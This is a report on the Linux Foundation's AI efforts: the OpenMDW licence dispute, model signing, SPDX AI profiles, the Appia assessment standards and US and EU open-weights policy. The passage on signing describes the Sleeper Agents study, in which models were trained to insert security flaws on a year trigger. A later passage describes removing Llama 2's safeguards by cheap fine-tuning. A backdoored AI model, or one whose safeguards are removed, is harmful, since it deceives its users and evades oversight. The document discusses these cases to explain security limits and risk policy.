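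Version 1.0 of the provision covered only patent suits, and the foundation extended it to copyright suits after feedback from corporate legal teams. Dolan described this as the only substantive change in version 1.1 of the licence, which the Linux Foundation (2026) released on 28 May 2026. Nvidia announced at the same time that it would use the licence for future releases in the Nemotron, Cosmos, Isaac GR00T and Ising model families, which cover AI agents, simulation, robotics and quantum computing.

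Nvidia now accounts for most of the licence's use. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, posted on the OpenMDW website on 31 August, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of model releases, 30 of them Nvidia's, from 12 publishers. The other publishers include Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity language models to the licence, and Poolside, which makes coding models. The count excludes copies that other people have compressed or converted, which makes it more meaningful than a count of downloadable files. The post also reports that the repository for OpenSeek-Small, a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI, contained OpenMDW-1.0 but its public listing had at times named a different licence, so a user who relied on the listing at those times would have followed the wrong terms.

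The MOF inspired OpenMDW, but on a strict reading of the MOF's 2024 rules, a model released entirely under OpenMDW would earn no class. The rules require a model's code to have an OSI-approved licence, and OpenMDW did not have that approval when companies began using it. White and colleagues allow some flexibility for equivalent licences, so the foundation may well accept its own licence, but OSI approval would remove the doubt.

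### The dispute over approval

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) on 13 August 2026 and wrote the next day that he knew of no earlier submission of a licence focused on AI models. The OSI had already received one, a set of licences called ModelGo, which its *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025) minutes describe as the first "serious" open-source AI licence submitted to it.

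The copyright provision drew the strongest objections. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer, gave the example of a programmer who publishes code under the MIT licence. A company includes that code in a model release under OpenMDW but removes the programmer's copyright notice, which the MIT licence requires it to keep. If the programmer uses the model and sues the company for removing the notice, the programmer loses the right to use the model.

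Dolan replied on 20 August that the programmer would have to give up only the model. The programmer could demand compliance and negotiate without penalty, and could still sue for damages or for an order to stop distribution. Dolan rejected an exception for suits in good faith because every plaintiff claims a legitimate case and a licence provides no way to judge motives. He cited OCLC-2.0 as a precedent, though he admitted he did not know it well. That OSI-approved licence ends if a user brings any intellectual property suit against a contributor over the software.

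This did not satisfy Chestek. In a later message, Chestek objected that the licence would make "a completely non-culpable party" surrender a claim even if the company had broken the MIT licence on purpose. Stefano Maffulli (2026), who questioned the reasoning, quoted the message in *For Approval*. Chestek considered patents a different case. One difference is that a company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but has to copy something to infringe a copyright.

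Dolan is right that copyright owners keep their claims, but the provision makes pursuing them riskier for owners who use the model. A novelist who doesn't use it loses nothing by suing, but a software company with products built on Nemotron could lose so much that it drops a justified case. Dolan also argued that if the owner won, the company being sued would probably have to stop distributing the model anyway. That seems less likely in Chestek's example, where the company could restore the missing notice and continue distributing the model. The licence doesn't provide for returning the programmer's rights afterwards.

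Richard Fontana, a Red Hat lawyer and former OSI board member, raised a second problem. It was unclear where one set of Model Materials ended and another began, so a lawsuit over one model might end a user's rights to documents about a different one. Dolan answered that the term covers only what a provider supplies together under one agreement. He offered to publish guidance encouraging providers to list the contents of each release, but saw no need to change the licence.

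In *For Approval*, Fontana (2026) then found an example in Nvidia's Nemotron-Parse-2.0 release. It includes a script of several hundred lines that converts tables from LaTeX, a typesetting system, into web pages and other formats. The script has no technical connection to AI, but Nvidia's licence file puts all the source code in the release under OpenMDW. Someone who sued over either the model or the script could therefore lose the right to use the other. Fontana thought this might break the ninth point of the OSI's software definition, which bars a licence from restricting other software that comes with the licensed software.

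Dolan had already argued that the ninth point does not apply, because the parts of a model release are a single licensed work and the weights are useless without the rest. The argument is convincing for the architecture, but not for a table converter script that works on its own. Nvidia could solve this by giving the script its own licence, but the package would then have one more licence to keep track of, which OpenMDW is supposed to prevent.

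On 24 August Dolan argued that some of the remaining objections were about what open-source licences ought to do, and that the OSI should discuss them as possible changes to its rules instead of applying them to a pending licence. Fontana replied that the rules already allow for such objections. Under the OSI's published process, it can reject a licence that reviewers agree does not ensure "software freedom", even if they can't identify a specific point it breaks. One reviewer, Simon Phipps, had explicitly said that OpenMDW does not provide it. In a message Fontana quoted, OSI board member McCoy Smith wrote that the board would need to know how any such test works in practice, including for future licences.

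The review was still open at the end of August, after 102 messages on the OSI's licence-review list in less than three weeks. Companies can use OpenMDW without the OSI's approval, as Nvidia already does. A rejection would probably matter most to businesses that let staff use only OSI-approved licences.

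## Security tools, compliance standards and policy positions

The Linux Foundation works on ways for people to check that the model files they downloaded are the ones the maker released, since a licence only covers what they may do with the model. It does this mainly through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software security foundation it hosts. In December 2022, three months after PyTorch moved to the Linux Foundation, an attack exploited this general kind of weakness in PyTorch's downloads.

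### The torchtriton attack

The nightly version of PyTorch, a test build released daily, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. Someone uploaded a different package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public collection of Python software. The standard installer, pip, gave PyPI priority over PyTorch's index, so it downloaded the wrong package. PyTorch (2022) explained this on 31 December, a day after learning of the attack.

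The fake package could collect usernames, system settings, the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent this data out through encrypted internet address lookups. Linux users who installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December got the package, but the malicious program ran only if their code loaded it, which PyTorch did not do by default. The stable version was safe. PyTorch switched to a package with a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. According to the security company Wiz (2022), the creator of the fake package denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data.

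The attacker only had to copy a package's name, not break into PyTorch's servers or change its code, because the installer did not check who had published the package.

### What a signed model proves

People who download models face a similar risk. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote that sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle gave users no sign that an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained. They also announced OpenSSF's tool for signing models, developed by engineers from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard format for the signatures.

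If Harrow signed Plover, its translation model, the process would work like this:

1. Harrow's signing program calculates a hash for every file in the release. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different one.
2. The program puts the hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with a private key that only Harrow has, and saves the signature in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
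4. A customer downloads the model and the signature, and uses Harrow's public key to confirm that Harrow signed the list.
5. The customer's program calculates the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If anyone has changed a file, the check fails.

Harrow could also sign with Sigstore, an OpenSSF project, without managing its own key. To check the signature, the customer would enter the account that should have signed the model and the service that authenticates that account, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

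With either method, the customer has to know whose signature to expect. An impostor can sign a fake Plover, and the check will succeed for anyone who enters the impostor's identity. Someone also has to run the check, and Maruseac and colleagues recommend doing so when a model reaches a download site, when a company chooses it for an application, and when a developer uses it to build another model. The tool would not have stopped the torchtriton attack, which involved ordinary software and an installer that didn't check for a signature.

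A valid signature is also no evidence that a model behaves well. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. If Harrow had unknowingly trained Plover on data that planted such a trigger, Plover's signature would still be valid. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that Sigstore's signatures also do not cover a model's outputs or the origin of its training data.

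Nvidia is the clearest example of a user of the standard. According to HiddenLayer, Nvidia is adopting it for its NGC catalogue, from which customers download the company's models and software. HiddenLayer helped to develop the standard, so it has an interest in reporting adoption. Signing the models in a catalogue also does not show that customers check the signatures.

### An ingredients list for a model

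SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a Linux Foundation format for listing the components of a product, along with their versions and licences. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products contain that component. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, extended the format to AI with two new profiles, or sets of fields.

| Profile | Examples of what a producer can record |
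|---|---|
| AI | Type of model, how the producer trained it, energy use, test results, known limitations, level of safety risk |
| Dataset | Size, how the producer collected and cleaned the data, known biases, whether it contains sensitive personal information |

SPDX can also link a model to the datasets its producer used for training and testing. If a collection of web pages turned out to contain stolen medical records, a company with complete SPDX files could find every model in its products that was trained on that collection. An SPDX file can describe a dataset that stays private, whereas the Model Openness Framework grades a producer on what it releases.

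The producer fills in the fields, and most of the AI-specific ones are optional. Sharif objects that SPDX provides no cryptographic check on what a producer writes. Signing could provide part of that check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), proposes tamper-proof records of this information, and OpenSSF is working with the coalition to add details such as data sources and hardware to its signature format. A signed record would show that Harrow wrote the description of Plover's data and that nobody has altered it since. An outsider would still need access to the data to check whether the description is true.

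### Appia and the evidence for regulators

Regulators and large customers want evidence of how an AI system performs and how its maker manages risk. Signatures and component lists do not provide this. In June 2026, the Linux Foundation announced the Appia Foundation to write specifications for assessing AI systems (Linux Foundation, 2026). Appia belongs to the Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that develops standards.

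International standards and laws often describe what a company should achieve but not how an assessor would test it. Appia plans one layer of specifications for the requirements and another for the assessment methods. According to Nemko Digital (2026), a testing company and founding member, the specifications are supposed to define which part of a system an assessor is examining, who is responsible for it, and what counts as a pass.

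Appia's "evidence pass-through" would let a company reuse another developer's evidence that a language model meets the criteria for models. A company that adapts the model to sort job applications, for example, would assess only its own changes and the way it uses the tool. This could save a lot of repeated work, but evidence about a model may stop being valid once someone retrains it or puts it to a new use. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, acknowledges that AI systems can change after deployment and behave differently from one use to another. The value of pass-through will depend on how strictly the specifications define when an assessor must test again.

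Passing an Appia assessment would not make a system legal. Nemko Digital describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status". The difference matters especially in the European Union, where companies that follow officially recognised European standards are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. Appia's specifications do not carry that presumption. Le Monde Informatique's *La fondation Appia évalue la conformité réglementaire des IA* reported that Appia says its specifications are not standards, though some of its criteria might become standards later. The article also questioned how one set of specifications could serve both the EU and the United States, where the rules are much looser.

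The Linux Foundation named 13 founding members, all businesses. They include the industrial companies Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron and Mitsubishi Electric, as well as Ericsson, Mastercard, the chip designer Arm, and Naaia, which helps companies comply with AI rules. Several have a direct interest in the assessment criteria. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make models that assessors would judge by them, Nemko sells assessments, and Armilla, Dawson's employer, sells insurance against AI failures. Dawson argues that insurers can trust a neutral body's criteria more than one company's private scheme. That is probably true, but neutrality between companies doesn't protect the public if they would all prefer an easier test. Appia plans to add an advisory board with academics and government representatives, which could help if the board has real influence.

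OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a more ambitious aim, a shared technical language that would let national institutions trust one another's work. Appia launched with a white paper and planned to release a fuller version and the detailed specifications in August 2026. As of early December, it was unclear whether Appia had done so. Until the specifications are available, nobody outside the working groups can judge how demanding they are.

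### The American inquiry into open weights

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for a public consultation on powerful models with downloadable weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, ran the consultation and accepted comments under docket NTIA-2023-0009 until 27 March 2024.

NTIA received 332 comments on open model weights, according to its final report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It is unclear whether the Linux Foundation submitted one or, if so, what it said. Notes 24 to 200 of the report, which cover most of the discussion of risks and benefits, cite comments from Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mozilla and many others, but none from the Linux Foundation. The Open Source Initiative sent its own letter and joined another drafted by Mozilla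 and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to its *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

In July 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions on publishing model weights were needed or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict publication for now, but to collect evidence about the risks, set thresholds for action, and be ready to restrict access if a model crossed them. NTIA acknowledged that this plan has a weakness, because evidence that a capability is dangerous might arrive only after someone has built or released a model that has it.

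President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, favoured openness more strongly than NTIA had. It treated open models as a way to spread American technology and values, left the decision to release weights to developers, and asked NTIA to help smaller businesses adopt open models. The plan also called for government testing of advanced models for national security risks, which kept some of the monitoring that NTIA had wanted.

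### Zemlin's economic case

Zemlin now argues for open AI largely on grounds of cost and competition. At a conference in Tokyo in December 2025, he said that open models performed nearly as well as closed ones at a much lower price, and that companies would get more value from efficient, shared software than from ever larger private models. If he is right, much of that value will come from projects the foundation hosts, such as PyTorch and vLLM.

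The foundation's research arm has published studies that support this case. Meta paid for *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI* (2025), which combined a review of earlier research with survey results. It reported that 89% of organisations using AI had some open-source AI in their systems, and that about two-thirds of the organisations surveyed considered it cheaper to deploy than proprietary AI. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, had an obvious interest in the findings. The 89% is also less impressive than it looks, because it could include companies that use PyTorch only to run a single internal tool.

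Nagle and Yue made a more specific estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They compared prices, test scores and usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to many models. Open models typically reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones and cost 87% less, but had about a fifth of the usage. They calculated that switching to cheaper open models wherever these were at least as good would save customers $24.8 billion a year. Nagle and Yue are academics, but Nagle also advises the Linux Foundation as its chief economist, and his laboratory receives money from it.

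The evidence for the price gap is stronger than the evidence for the savings. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can easily switch models, so their habits may not represent the whole market. Companies may also have good reasons to pay more that test scores do not capture, such as reliability or legal protection. Both studies measure benefits to users and neither estimates the harm from misuse, so they cannot show whether a particular model is safe to release.

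### The objection that weights cannot be recalled

A company that sells access to a closed model can block an abusive customer or quickly change the model, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. Hugging Face can remove a file, but people who have already downloaded it can still share it. The French company Mistral published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator who could take the file down. OpenAI told NTIA that it had helped disrupt government-backed hackers who were misusing its models, and that it could not have done so if they had been running the weights on their own computers.

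Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. NTIA cited *BadLlama*, a 2023 paper that reported removing the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's abilities. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may not be a lasting solution either. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, someone had fine-tuned it on data about viruses that infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, but the same method could work with more dangerous ones.

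Model signing lets a careful customer confirm that a copy is Harrow's original, but it can't prevent any of this, because someone who has removed the safeguards on purpose doesn't need Harrow's signature.

Supporters of open models reply that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and books. Many respondents to NTIA, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub, made this argument, and NTIA adopted the idea. Users can also get around the rules of closed models, and can sometimes remove safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. In a 2024 RAND study that NTIA cited, teams planning a simulated biological attack did not produce significantly more workable plans with a language model than with the internet alone. The models in that study were far weaker than today's, so it is poor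 evidence about current releases.

Evidence on marginal risk sometimes weakens the case for openness. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024), which set out a method for measuring marginal risk, found that open image models increased the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had already used the models to make such images, and no company could block the requests.

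The answer also depends on what closed models can do and who may use them. Suppose the developers of a closed model discover a dangerous ability and give it only to vetted customers. An open model that matches it a year later offers nothing new technically, but it gives the ability to everyone else, so the marginal risk is large. If each release is compared only with the one before it, every increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing, and no release can be undone.

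Marginal risk is still the right thing to assess, because banning a harmless model has real drawbacks. But it has to be assessed before each release, based on that model's actual abilities and on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. NTIA's plan to monitor the gap between closed and open models would give governments some warning. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy estimated the gap at about a year and a half, while other respondents thought it was shorter or impossible to estimate.

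### The EU's exemptions for open source

The European Union's AI Act took effect on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, with several key provisions in force by August 2026, according to *EU AI Act and copyright*, an unofficial draft guide from the Apache Software Foundation. The Act contains two exemptions for open source.

The EU AI Act has two exemptions for open-source AI. The first covers AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are put on the market for a high-risk use, such as hiring, or fall under the Act's bans or its transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. The second covers developers of general-purpose models who publish the weights under an open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use. They don't have to prepare the technical documents that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies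 building on the model, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The second exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold is easier to apply than marginal risk, because a developer knows before release how much computing it has used. It is also cruder, because the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers may still publish the weights of such a model, but they must first assess and reduce its risks.

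Linux Foundation Europe put more of its public effort into a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital components. The European Commission's 2022 proposal exempted open-source software only outside commercial activity. Open-source groups feared that a non-profit hosting code for paying companies would count as a manufacturer and face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. In April 2023, Linux Foundation Europe and other groups argued in an open letter that the law would discourage open-source development and that its drafters had not consulted open-source developers. Linux Foundation Europe also ran its own campaign to change the text.

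The final version of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, created a new role, the "open-source software steward", for organisations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The Linux Foundation fits this description for much of what it hosts, probably including PyTorch and the software development kits for the Model Context Protocol. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, where it is involved in development, report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Stewards face no fines under the Act, and individuals who contribute code to products they aren't responsible for have no obligations.

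Linux Foundation Europe therefore got most of what it wanted, though stewards still have legal duties that are new to many foundations. Companies that sell products containing the code, many of them foundation members, have heavier duties. They have to fix flaws in the open-source parts as well as in their own code, and report any they find in the open-source parts to the maintainers. Manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of the remaining requirements apply from 11 December 2027.
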